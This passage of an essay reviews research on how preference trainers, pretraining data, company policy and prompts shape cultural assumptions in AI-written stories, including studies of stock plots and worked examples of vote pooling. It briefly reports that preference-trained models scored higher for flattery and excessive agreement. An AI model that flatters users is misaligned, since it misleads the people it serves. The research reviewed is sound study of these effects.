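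Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five scales. This is weak evidence against the view that nationality is the main thing trainers pass on, because the study compared only two rich Western countries.

### From ratings to models

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train separate models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, with the same number of ratings on each side. They repeated this with seven open models of between 1 billion and 14 billion weights, all "uncensored" versions with little or no safety training left. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, gave each reply a toxicity score from 0 to 1 and marked it as emotionally aware or not.

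Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' instead of conservatives' ratings raised the share of emotionally aware replies by 4.9 percentage points, and training on White instead of Black participants' ratings raised it by 4.6. (The paper's introduction gives the three gaps as 3.4, 5.0 and 4.7 points.) Training on everybody's ratings together raised that share by 8.3 points over the untrained models, so the gap between training on liberals' and conservatives' ratings was more than half as large as the gain from training on everybody's.

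Conservative and Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the replies, yet the models trained on their ratings showed less of it, which seems odd at first. Since DPO only compares replies, generous marking alone wouldn't produce a different model. Perhaps generous raters leave fewer clear rejections to learn from. Another possibility is that GPT-4o-mini grades emotional awareness much as White and liberal raters would. Two human experts checked 50 of its grades and agreed with 85% on average, but they couldn't settle this unless they came from the groups in question. The paper calls the higher scores "improvements", but a panel of Black readers might disagree if asked which model understood them better.

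The p-values, which run from 0.001 to 0.010, are also a problem because they come from pooling the seven models, which all learned from the same sets of ratings. They show that the gap doesn't depend much on the choice of model, but not that another sample of women and men would produce it. The samples were fairly small, too. The 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, so they can't have covered more than about two fifths of the 1,761 replies, and the White participants' ratings will have covered a partly different set. Training two models on two random halves of the women would have shown how much models differ by chance alone.

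Still, three gaps hold up across seven models, which is better evidence than anyone had before that a group's judgements of a trait affect that trait in the model.

### Did anything spill over?

Models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness from those trained on men's. Models within the political and ethnic pairs, which were trained on ratings of emotional awareness, did not differ significantly in toxicity. Ali and colleagues conclude that models take on a group's values without unintended changes in unrelated behaviour.

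Another of their experiments shows that the two traits move together, so "unrelated" is too strong. Training on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as the 0.083 from training on emotional awareness itself. Training on emotional awareness alone cut toxicity by about 0.146. The differences between groups did not carry over to the second trait, but they were so small to begin with that a fainter version would have been hard to detect.

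### How much do "women" agree?

Women often disagreed with one another in their ratings, so a model trained on those ratings may not reflect a shared women's point of view. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa. It was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men. The other groups ranged from 0.33 for conservatives to 0.44 for Black participants. Across all five rating scales, people who rated the same reply gave it different ratings in 85% of cases, counting "agree" and "strongly agree" as different.

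Individuals also gave ratings that look contradictory. When they found a reply emotionally aware, they rated it as toxic about a fifth of the time. A reply can show sympathy for an angry user by insulting whoever made him angry.

Each group's model therefore reflects a slight overall preference among people who disagree with each other. Hiring one woman instead of one man would not reliably produce the effect, since those two people might easily differ in the opposite direction.

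### Choices that mattered more than the trainers

In the same paper, the researchers varied how they collected and combined the ratings. All the differences below are on the toxicity score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| What the researchers changed | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point ratings instead of two-point | 0.044 |
| Every rating instead of a majority vote | 0.084 |
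| DPO instead of GRPO, another training method | 0.139 |

On this evidence, the method used to merge the ratings can change a model more than the gender of the raters. The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because it comes from models trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together.

Keeping every rating cut toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, while a majority vote cut it by 0.158. The paper's headline claim that preserving disagreement works 53% better comes from this comparison. Ali and colleagues infer that majority votes discard minority views that contain useful warnings. Having more data probably explains little of the advantage. The full set has about three ratings for each reply and a vote leaves one, but averaging also leaves one, and it cut toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping every rating.

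A more mundane explanation fits both results. With about three raters and five possible answers, there is often no majority. If one person says "agree", one "neutral" and one "disagree", the researchers' rule picks one of the three at random, while an average gives "neutral". That would explain why the majority vote did barely better than taking a single random rater's answer, which cut toxicity by 0.146. Averaging also hides dissent but succeeded, which suggests that the harm came from discarding information, regardless of whose it was. Training only on replies where everyone agreed did worst, with a cut of 0.039, but that rule discards about 85% of the replies.

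Most people want less toxicity, so it's fairly clear what "works better" means for that trait. It wouldn't be as clear for rhyme, where keeping every poet's vote might make a model more responsive to poets without making its poems better.

### Do national opinions come along?

Trainers might, in theory, pass on cultural views unrelated to the traits they are judging. For example, trainers who only compare replies about hotels might also pass on what people in their country think about religion or the family. A small Stanford student project tested almost exactly this and found no reliable sign of it.

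*Do LLMs Learn Hidden Preferences from Neutral Feedback*, an informal write-up of a student project, describes four copies of a model with half a billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. The students trained each copy with DPO on about 600 choices made by people in one country: the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico. The choices came from PRISM, a 2023 project in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and rated the replies. The students left out conversations about values or controversial subjects. They then gave the four models 2,556 multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys and compared the answers with those of each country's public.

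All four models matched American and British opinion best, with a similarity of about 0.74 out of 1, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for Chilean and Mexican opinion. None had a statistically reliable advantage on its own country's opinions, and the Chilean model did comparatively badly on Chile.

The style results were only slightly more positive. Three of the 22 features the students measured differed reliably between the American and British models' writing. The American model used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British model asked more questions. About one of the 22 would be expected to differ this much by chance alone. A program using these features to tell the two models apart was right 53% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing.

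The colon result is weak evidence. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so Americans and British people were judging replies to different questions, and a group that asks for more lists may reward more colons. The author also notes that a lucky random start might explain why the British model did well overall. The null result on opinions is also weak, as the author admits, because with 600 choices and such a small model, a real effect could have gone unnoticed.

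The project took its inspiration from Anthropic's finding that a model could acquire another model's preference for owls from lists of numbers the other had written. This didn't work reliably when the two had different base models, which suggests that the numbers contained patterns specific to one model. A human trainer doesn't share a base model with the model she trains, so the finding gives little reason to expect that a Chilean trainer's opinions could pass to a model through her choice between two hotel recommendations.

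*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) used 554 questions from Reddit on topics such as the best and worst countries, and found that a public reward model ranked countries much as Americans do. The language models it examined kept their base models' rankings when preference training included no such questions, so a reward model can have a bias that doesn't affect training because the relevant questions never come up.

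### Teaching the opinions directly

Neutral conversations may be too weak a signal. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger one. They trained six open models on World Values Survey questions and paraphrases of them, paired with answers based on how Germans or Mexicans had responded. The experiment shows how far national opinions spread when models are taught them directly. It doesn't test the effect of feedback, because no trainer judged anything.

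They tested the models on four questions left out of the training, about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. For each question, the models answered as several hundred kinds of person, defined by country, age, education and so on. The score combined how closely each group's answers matched the survey, how much the groups differed from one another, and whether the right groups resembled each other. German training raised the score in 21 of 48 comparisons and lowered it in 23. Mexican training raised it in 19 and lowered it in 23.

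That score is a demanding test, because a model could sound German without knowing how retired Germans differ from students. The average answer is a fairer guide to whether a national outlook spread. When the models wrote full answers, Mexican training moved the average 0.037 closer to the Mexican average on a scale from 0 to 1, but German training moved it 0.087 further from the German average. All the training and testing was in English, which may have weakened the effect. Even so, if a model can learn how Germans answer some survey questions and then move away from their answers on others, training it on the chatbot replies Germans prefer seems unlikely to spread a national outlook better.

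One study seems to contradict this. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), Oh, Deepak and colleagues adjusted reward models to PRISM ratings from single countries. The models' scores for survey answers then moved closer to the national results in Chile, Mexico and Canada, from about 83% similarity to about 92%. In Australia the similarity fell slightly. But Oh and colleagues had chosen these four countries because their method had already done best there on another test. Their training data also included controversial conversations, in which people may have been judging the same opinions that were being tested. And they didn't check whether the model adjusted to Chilean ratings matched Chile better than it matched Canada, so the three similar gains could easily come from a general change in how the models spread their scores.

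### What most trainers share

Oh and colleagues' other results suggest why national differences are so hard to find. They started with two general reward models and measured how often each predicted which reply people in a given country preferred. Training the stronger one on that country's ratings raised its average accuracy only from 62.6% to 62.9%, and their own method reached 63.0% at best. The country ratings therefore added little to what the general model could already predict, though other data might add more.

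They also tried training the stronger model only on the choices where a country's raters disagreed with the general model. Average accuracy fell to 39%, worse than chance. For example, the general model had predicted about 69% of Canadian raters' choices correctly, but a version trained only on the disagreements got so many of the other choices wrong that its accuracy fell to 36%. For Mexican raters, the general model's predictions were barely better than chance, and training on the disagreements left accuracy about the same.

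In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found much the same with individuals. They trained one version of Llama 3.1 on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings and another that also learned a small adjustment for each person. Two years after the original project, 530 of the participants talked to these two models, the ordinary Llama, and a version with a description of the participant in its instructions, without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the ordinary one and the personal model 5.8 points above it. Training on a person's own ratings therefore added about 1.5 points to the gain from everyone's ratings. Each person had given only about 46 ratings on average, so more data might reveal more individual taste.

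Not all of the crowd's shared preferences reflected good judgement. An AI grader scored the conversations on scales from 1 to 10. The two versions trained on PRISM scored 0.50 higher than the two with no extra training for flattery and excessive agreement, and 0.63 higher for presenting themselves as a companion. They also scored 0.46 higher for being specific, which most people would count as an improvement, and were very slightly less willing to take a position.

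Their first replies were also longer, averaging about 355 characters against 306 for the ordinary Llama. (The paper's figure of 71 extra characters also includes the version with the personal description, which wrote least.) Yet the models in the original project had instructions to stay under 50 words so that length wouldn't sway the ratings. An extra 100 characters in a first reply went with 57% higher odds that participants would choose it, and flattering conversations got higher ratings even after the researchers allowed for length.

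Pooling trainers' votes explains a good deal of this. If half the trainers prefer formal replies and half prefer casual ones, their votes largely cancel out. But if nearly all of them slightly prefer longer and friendlier replies, their votes add up, and training can then amplify that preference, as it may with a word like "underscores". Shared preferences are therefore the most likely to reach a model, and a company won't notice them by comparing groups of trainers.

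### From replies to stories

A group of trainers can shift the traits it judges in a model's writing, by a few points in the best experiment so far. Nobody has shown that trainers pass on opinions about things they never judged, but the tests have been small or indirect.

All of this evidence comes from conversation, and literature could differ in either direction. Flattery has no obvious counterpart in a poem, so the preference that PRISM's participants most clearly shared may not matter there. But a single reward for "better writing" covers many more features than a toxicity rating does, which leaves more room for a group's taste.

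In fiction, the traits being judged are also much harder to separate from unrelated opinions. When a trainer compares two stories about a family dinner, choosing the better one also means choosing its holiday, its guests and the grandmother's blessing, whereas comparing two replies about a hotel doesn't involve judging anybody's religion.

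## Where do the cultural assumptions in AI stories come from?

Some of the cultural assumptions in AI stories may be in place before any trainer states a preference. A trainer who compares two stories about a family dinner can choose only between the stories the model wrote. If both families live in a village that has forgotten its traditions, she can't choose a family that lives in a city flat and remembers its traditions.

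### One plot for 236 countries

For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) sent OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini requests such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". They collected 50 stories for each of 236 countries and territories, 11,800 in all, and most had the same plot. The protagonist lives in a small town or returns to one from the city. The town has lost touch with its heritage, or a developer wants to knock it down. The protagonist organises a festival or something similar, and the community recovers. In a story for Ghana, the young are "absorbed in smartphones and the lure of the city" until the protagonist teaches everyone the traditional dances.

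The national details are roughly what a tourist would expect. Twenty of the 50 Norwegian stories are called "The Whispering Pines", and the heroine is often a Freya (a rare name in Norway today) who meets a spirit in the forest. Norway's best-known folktales have nearly the opposite plot. Askeladden leaves home, tricks his opponents and wins the princess, and he doesn't return to organise his community. Palestinian stories nearly always include an olive tree. In one of them, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp, and the villagers return after years of murals, vigils and protests abroad lead to a peace agreement. The assumption that community spirit settles conflicts is harder to notice than a detail like the olive tree.

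Rettberg and Wigers closely read only the stories for four countries and sampled the rest, so "most" is partly an impression. But *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) found something similar by counting. The researchers had five models write children's stories on 125 topics for 193 nationalities, then deleted the words most closely tied to each nationality until a classifier could no longer tell the countries apart. This took deleting 9% to 17% of the vocabulary, and the remaining text shared more long phrases across countries than the full stories did. In an example the researchers made up, Mark becomes Biren, the coffee shop becomes a tea shop and baseball practice becomes cricket practice, but the character still returns the extra change.

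The two studies are consistent with each other, although a request for a children's story about honesty invites a simple moral tale, and a method based on words could miss differences in plot.

### What local readers notice

Other assumptions are noticeable only to someone from the place where a story is set. For *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) first showed stories by GPT-4 to 24 people from different parts of India. In one story, a man called Rajeev wakes to the smell of filter coffee, "a staple in every South Indian household". A participant replied that many people there prefer tea. In another story, the priest at a temple is called Father Thomas, though "Father" is a Christian title.

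The researchers then recruited 108 annotators from 71 places in India. Each read five stories set in a place they knew well, in English or one of 13 Indian languages, and marked any errors. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the stories. The annotators found at least one error in 88% of the 540 stories, and 5.42 errors per story on average.

Those figures need some care because they include errors in spelling, grammar and logic. Cultural inaccuracies, counted separately from clichés and oversimplifications, averaged 0.8 per English story. None of the six models is current. Each story had only one annotator, who was asked to find faults, and nobody marked human stories in the same way. A novelist from Delhi writing about a village in Odisha might also have a few faults marked.

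Surprisingly, the models could often correctly answer questions about details that the stories got wrong. Bhagat and colleagues turned the errors into 1,683 questions, and the models correctly answered about 77% of those in English and 60% of those in Indian languages. They did about as well on questions drawn from their own mistakes. Some correct answers were lucky guesses, since 43% of the English questions were multiple choice or true-or-false. A question also draws attention to the doubtful detail, while a request for a story doesn't. Even so, missing knowledge can't explain all the errors.

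### How to separate the sources

A cultural assumption in an AI story could come from the pretraining text, the company's instructions and policies, the trainers, or the user's prompt. To separate these sources, researchers have to change one while keeping the others the same.

| Possible source | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The base model | All later training, and the prompt |
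| Company policy | The sample answers, written principles or filters | The base model, the trainers and the prompt |
| Trainers | The people who judge | The base model, the texts they judge and the policy |
| Prompt | The wording, the language or the country named | The finished model |

Researchers more often compare a base model with its tuned version, which is easier. This comparison shows the combined effect of all the later training, but can't separate the effect of policy from that of the trainers. Most of these comparisons use survey questions, which are much easier to score than stories.

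### The pretraining text

The clearest evidence that pretraining is one source comes from reward models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that ten reward models gave to different one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Meta's Llama ranked words such as "freedom" and "success" higher than those built on Google's Gemma, which ranked "love" and "friends" higher. The difference held when the preference data and training procedure were identical, and it also appeared in the base models. Reward models trained on the same trainers' votes could therefore favor somewhat different stories depending on their base model, though nobody has tested this on anything longer than a word.

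*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used a version of the same design, swapping the instruction data between base models. The resulting models' biases were more like those of models with the same base than those of models with the same instruction data. However, these biases were errors of reasoning, and cultural assumptions may behave differently.

Pretraining probably also explains some of the thin local detail. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) examined what the open model OLMo-7B wrote about food and clothing in 110 cultures. Cultures that appear often in its pretraining text got more memorised items specific to them, and some that appear rarely got none. The model also tended to produce extremely common items whichever culture the request named.

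Adding more text from a culture might not be enough to fix this. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) found that models working in Arabic had trouble even with some very common names and terms, because those words also have other meanings. The gap between Arab and Western items was smaller when the test was in English.

Some researchers attribute more to pretraining than they have shown. *DiSCo* (2026) reports that six models, given no cultural context, picked the British or American option about 35% of the time, although these were only two of the 12 cultures on offer. It attributes this to an imbalance in the training data. That may well be right, but all six models had been through later training, which could have produced the same lean. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), however, reports that a model called AceGPT didn't move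 towards Arab survey values after extra training on Arabic text. That test used only ten questions, all in English, so it doesn't settle whether pretraining is the source either.

The overuse of the name "Elias" in AI stories can't be explained by its frequency in the pretraining text. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four small recent models, using requests as plain as "Write a story." Half of the stories had a lighthouse. "Elias" was about 900 times as common as in contemporary novels, but it was rare in the pretraining text of OLMo 3, the one model whose data they could search. Something after pretraining must have made the name common.

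### The company's choices

In 2024, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* compared base models with their tuned versions on 245 questions that pollsters had asked in seven countries. Answers from the base version of Llama 2 agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans, by 2.5 percentage points, but the chat version's answers agreed more with Americans, by 3.5 points. Tuning also shifted the answers toward Americans relative to Jordanians and Chinese people, but not relative to Germans or Australians.

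GPT-4 supplied the preference judgements for three of the four chat models in the study, so human votes can't have shaped that stage directly. An earlier study also gives some reason to doubt that the assumptions come from American trainers. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) studied an Anthropic model whose feedback came mainly from North Americans. Its answers were closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Yet the amount of RLHF made no strong difference to whose opinions it matched, which surprised the researchers. Anthropic had also given the model written principles, some of which encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States. The researchers didn't test a version without these principles, so they may have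 helped a little or not at all.

The sample answers that a company trains its model on seem to matter more. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same base models on two public sets of sample answers. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, made a small Llama model take a neutral position on immigration 38 percentage points more often. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written exercises, barely changed the same model's neutrality but raised its support for immigration by 15 points. The researchers think WildChat's neutrality came from GPT-3.5, which wrote its answers and tended to avoid taking sides. If so, one company's policy reached another company's model through the training examples.

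Bhatia and colleagues also conclude that ordinary preference training does little to change these positions, because the chosen and rejected answers usually express similar values. But their own table shows that two of the three methods they tried raised support for action on climate change by 20 and 27 points.

Later training doesn't push every model the same way either. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined cases where local custom conflicts with personal preference. Tuning made Llama and Qwen more likely to favor the person's preference, and DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to favor custom. Different company policies or different trainers could explain this.

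In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the openings of published stories to four versions of one OLMo model, taken from different stages of training, and compared the continuations with the real ones. Human writers linger on a subject and then jump to another. With stories from *The New Yorker*, the base model's movement between subjects was 8% less uneven than the human writers', and the gap grew to 15% after training on sample answers and about 22% in later stages. Conflict and surprise also became rarer. More than a third of the flattening was therefore present before any tuning, at least as measured by unevenness. Li and colleagues say their design can't identify which data or rewards caused the rest.

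Rettberg and Wigers suspect that filtering and safety training helped remove violence from the Palestinian and Israeli stories. Companies have good reasons to stop their models from inciting violence, but a model that learns to avoid incitement can also learn to avoid conflict, which most plots need. To test this, someone would have to train the same base model with and without the safety examples and compare the stories that the two versions write.

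### The trainers

Hamilton and Mimno searched OLMo 3's later training data for eleven stock words, including "Elias" and "lighthouse". The words appeared in 3.0% of the stories among the sample answers, 8.0% of those in the preference data and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. From these figures, preferences seem at first to be partly responsible for the stock words.

However, they counted only the preferred story in each pair. If the rejected story also had a lighthouse, the choice between them isn't evidence that trainers prefer lighthouses. They also speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult material, which leaves a lonely lighthouse keeper as the safe option. In that case, the lighthouse would come from policy, even if no trainer liked it.

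Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, came closer to isolating the effect of whose opinions are in the data. They built 11 training sets in which the share of answers matching the majority view of one American group, such as Democrats, ranged from 0% to 100%. The remaining answers matched the majority view of another group. Every training sequence they tried exaggerated the imbalance on questions the training had covered. The effect was weaker on other questions and when the model reasoned before answering. The experiment shows that an unbalanced pool of opinions can skew a model's answers, but the models learned survey answers directly, and trainers who only compare stories may have much less influence.

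The opinions also spread to other models. Liu and colleagues trained new models on the opinionated models' answers to ordinary tasks, with no opinion questions included, and the new models picked up the same leanings. A cultural assumption in a story could therefore come from trainers at a company that had no part in building the model that wrote it.

Experiments that change only the trainers have found shifts of a few points in the traits being judged, but they used chatbot replies, not stories. A good test for stories would give Ghanaian and American trainers the same drafts about Ghana and train a separate model on each group's choices. The drafts would have to differ in plot, because neither group can reject a festival ending if every draft has one.

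### The prompt

Anyone who asks for "a Norwegian story" is asking the model to make the story look Norwegian, which most Norwegians don't set out to do when they write one. This can lead the model to exaggerate. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is acceptable, it chose "morally unacceptable" 0.8% of the time. When they asked how a Russian would answer, the figure rose to 73.9%, compared with about 31% among actual Russians. Translating questions into Russian without naming the country didn't bring the answers closer to Russian opinion.

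Small changes in the wording of a prompt also affect the stories. Rettberg and Wigers included the word "potential" in their request because gpt-4o-mini otherwise tended to summarise existing novels. When they later left it out, most of the stories were in the language of the country concerned.

The prompt can explain the fjords and some of the stereotypes, but it doesn't explain the sameness, since Hamilton and Mimno got lighthouses from prompts that didn't mention a country. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by ten models with stories by people on a Reddit writing forum and found the models' stories consistently more alike. Telling a model what to avoid, or making its choice of words more random, didn't make the stories much more varied.

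Most likely, pretraining supplies the symbols and some of the flatness, later training narrows the range of plots, and the prompt determines which country's symbols appear. No one yet knows how much of the narrowing is due to trainers and how much to policy.

### When is a cultural prior wanted?

Cultural assumptions still have a place in a model's writing. A Hebrew poet who never alluded to the Bible would be a worse poet, and the workshop's trainers taught allusion on purpose. Stories also need some assumptions about things like food, family or manners.

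*TALES* found that Llama 3.3 made the fewest errors per story but also included the fewest culturally specific items, about 46 compared with 87 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model can make fewer errors by leaving out details that tie a story to a particular place. Gemini got the smallest share of its items wrong, and the annotators found its stories the easiest to relate to.

A cultural assumption causes problems when it is hidden or out of place. Readers expect biblical allusion in a book of Hebrew poems, but it would be a mistake in a story about a Hindu wedding. An interchangeable plot can be useful too, since a publisher may want one tale about honesty with local names for each country. But someone who asks for a Norwegian story and gets one about a festival can't know that the Ghanaian version is much the same. A fair test is whether the person asking could have predicted the assumption and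 can remove it by asking.

The remaining question is how to teach a prior without turning it into a stereotype. Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026), in *From annotation to reasoning*, discuss a story by the Danish writer Karen Blixen in which old Madam Bæk reaches Copenhagen after a hard winter journey. The narrator compares her arrival to entering the "new Jerusalem" of the Book of Revelation, then describes ordinary streets. The text fits both readings that scholars could give the image, as a reference to her approaching death or as a gentle joke about a practical woman who would inspect heaven as she inspects Copenhagen.

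Suppose a scholar compares two essays by a model and prefers the one about death. Her vote doesn't record why, so the model might learn that heavenly imagery in Danish fiction means death. Hershcovich and colleagues call this treating "a situated expression as a timeless cultural fact", and it is similar to learning that Norway means Freya.

Hershcovich and colleagues propose asking scholars separately whether an essay contains errors, how well its evidence supports its reading, and how plausible the reading is. Scholars who disagree about Madam Bæk could still agree on the first two. The training data would include several defensible readings, with comments on the strengths and weaknesses of each. This is still a research plan. Collecting comments on particular passages costs more than collecting votes, and the researchers warn that a model may learn only to sound cautious, or to drop a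 good reading whenever somebody objects.

A poetry trainer could easily borrow the idea by explaining what one allusion does for one speaker in one poem. That would at least give the model a reason to leave the allusion out of the next poem, whereas it can apply a rule like "Use more biblical allusions" to any poem.

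## Would more varied trainers and lessons help?

The first remedy Tohar and colleagues proposed was a more diverse set of trainers. But a company can hire people with very different tastes and still lose most of those differences before they reach the model.

### Fifty-five trainers who count as eighteen

The effective number of trainers corrects a headcount for how unevenly the work is divided:

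> effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squares of each trainer's share of the judgements)

Ten trainers who each supply a tenth of the judgements have an effective number of ten. If a project has 55 trainers and five of them supply half the judgements, with the work split evenly within each group, each of the five has a 10% share and each of the other 50 has a 1% share. The squares of all the shares add up to 0.05 + 0.005, or 0.055, and dividing 1 by that total gives an effective number of about 18.

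Real projects can be just as lopsided. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Anthropic's 2022 data came from 115 trainers, 20 of whom supplied 80% of it. Even if those 20 divided their work evenly, and the other 95 did too, the effective number of trainers is only about 31. *Cultivating Pluralism* also introduced a newer dataset, Community Alignment, with 3,603 trainers in five countries. The median trainer made 67 comparisons and the average was about 65, which suggests that no small group made most of the comparisons.

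The effective number counts people, though, and people can share a taste. Ten poets from one workshop still count as ten.

### How pooling defeats variety

Suppose a company recruits two camps of poets with opposite tastes. The first supplies 60% of the judgements and prefers free verse to rhyme in 80% of pairs. The second supplies the other 40% and prefers free verse in 20% of pairs. If the company pools the judgements, free verse wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of them.

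Ideal preference training at a β of 0.1 raises the odds to the tenth power, so a model that started out writing the two forms equally often would end up writing free verse about 92% of the time, even though the 56% looks like a fair summary of a divided group. Only about 8% of the poems would rhyme, while rhymers supplied 40% of the judgements. Recruiting more poets in the same proportions would only make the 56% more precise. Moving to a 55/45 split of poets would help, but the model would still write free verse about 77% of the time.

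*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives a similar example in which 60% of trainers like direct answers, 40% like caveats, and the trained model ends up direct. DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO also has no theory of whose preferences count.

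With more than two kinds of poem, the result also depends on the rule for combining trainers' preferences. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that an idealised form of ordinary reward training ranks texts the same way as a voting rule, the Borda count. A text's score is the chance that a randomly chosen trainer prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

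Suppose 100 trainers compare three poems about coffee: one strange, one mild and one suited to a greeting card. Fifty-five trainers rank the strange poem first, the mild one second and the greeting-card one last. The other 45 rank the mild poem first, the greeting-card one second and the strange one last.

| Poem | Votes against the other two poems | Borda score | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
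| Strange | 55 and 55 | 55% | 2 |
| Mild | 45 and 100 | 72.5% | 1 |
| Greeting card | 45 and 0 | 22.5% | 0 |

Most trainers prefer the strange poem to either of the others, but the mild one gets the highest reward. If the developers reduce each comparison to a majority verdict, as many do, the strange poem wins. The same trainers would therefore teach a model different things under the two rules. Neither rule is always better. Majority verdicts did worse when Ali and colleagues trained models to be less toxic, though random tie-breaking may explain much of that.

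The greeting card is nobody's favourite, but including it changes the winner. Without it, the strange poem beats the mild one by 55 to 45. Adding near-copies of the card would raise the mild poem's score further, because the mild poem beats each of them. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk with language models, whose drafts often differ only slightly in wording.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) points out that the Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If the 55 trainers who love the strange poem pretend to like the mild one least, the mild poem's score drops to 45% and their favourite wins. Trainers who see only two drafts at a time would find this hard to plan, but one with an agenda could vote against anything mild.

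### The poem nobody offered

Trainers can't vote for a text that isn't among the drafts. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* compares this to offering somebody an apple or a banana when they want a mamey, a tropical fruit. In another of its examples, a grieving user might want a reply that draws on their faith. If every draft is secular, even a devout group of trainers will produce secular data.

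To find out how often this happens, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person picked one of four replies to each of 20 everyday requests. The researchers had prepared three of the replies, two reflecting opposite values and one balanced, and Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote the fourth without special instructions. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models. People's choices varied widely within every country. The models' replies in English nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

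Some of the contrast probably comes from differences in how much data was collected. Each person's position on each scale was based on only about seven choices, so people would have looked somewhat varied even if they all shared the same outlook. The models' positions were based on more requests, so they would vary less by chance. But chance can't explain why all 21 models leaned the same way.

When the researchers drew four ordinary replies from a model, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time. When they asked for four replies at once that should "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. In a training experiment, GPT-4o simulated trainers with a particular outlook by picking the replies that best fitted it. Models trained on its choices among ordinary replies hardly moved towards that outlook, even when the replies came from 21 different models. When the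 replies came from a single model but were deliberately varied, the trained versions beat the original in about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

Those comparisons show that varied trainers wouldn't help if the drafts they chose between were all alike. They don't show that devout people would like the results, because GPT-4o also did the judging. A company collecting votes on poems could ask for four drafts that differ in form, mood and what happens in them. It could also add a button for rejecting all four. Kirk and colleagues found that most comparison tasks lacked this option.

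The problem is smaller in a workshop, where a poet who wants a mamey can ask for one, though she still has to notice that it's missing.

### Keeping each trainer's votes

A pooled result of 56% for free verse could come from two camps with strong tastes, as above, or from everybody leaning very slightly towards free verse. The pooled record is the same in both cases, even though strong, divided tastes call for two kinds of poem and a slight shared preference hardly matters.

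A developer can tell the divided group from the lukewarm one by keeping an anonymous label for each trainer and looking at pairs of votes by the same person. A trainer who judges two pairs will favour the same form both times in 68% of cases in the divided group, but in only 51% in the lukewarm group. Halpern and colleagues describe similar formal results, in which two comparisons per person can reveal divisions that one comparison can't.

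Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, urge developers to publish every trainer's judgements, which cost almost nothing to store. They note that HelpSteer2, a widely used dataset, at first included only the average of its trainers' scores. They cite evidence that trainers disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in that dataset and another, and that error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

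Getting enough judgements from each person is expensive. In *Rushes*, Xu, Leandro and colleagues logged 44,226 choices that 8,167 people made while playing branching stories written by AI. That is only about five choices per player, too few to show much about anyone's taste. Community Alignment has far more judgements per person, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Its trainers earned between $28 and $90 an hour.

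A form that accepts more than one answer would also preserve information. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reports that for 79% of the prompts in its study, picking a single winner discarded at least one response that had also passed the majority threshold. If most trainers would be happy with either of two endings, choosing one records a preference the group doesn't have.

### A model for each group

Once the votes have labels, a developer can train a separate reward model for each camp. In the running example, a model trained with one camp's reward model would write almost nothing but that camp's favourite form, since odds of 4 to 1 become about a million to one at a β of 0.1. If the company then draws 60% of its poems from the free-verse model and 40% from the rhyme model, readers get roughly that mix instead of 92% free verse and 8% rhyme.

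Halpern and colleagues also describe a way to do this without sorting the trainers beforehand. The developer fits a small set of reward models, each internally consistent, whose combined choices reproduce the split in the votes. With any such method, each reward model learns from fewer judgements unless the company pays for more. A 60/40 mix also still reflects which trainers were hired, and readers may divide differently.

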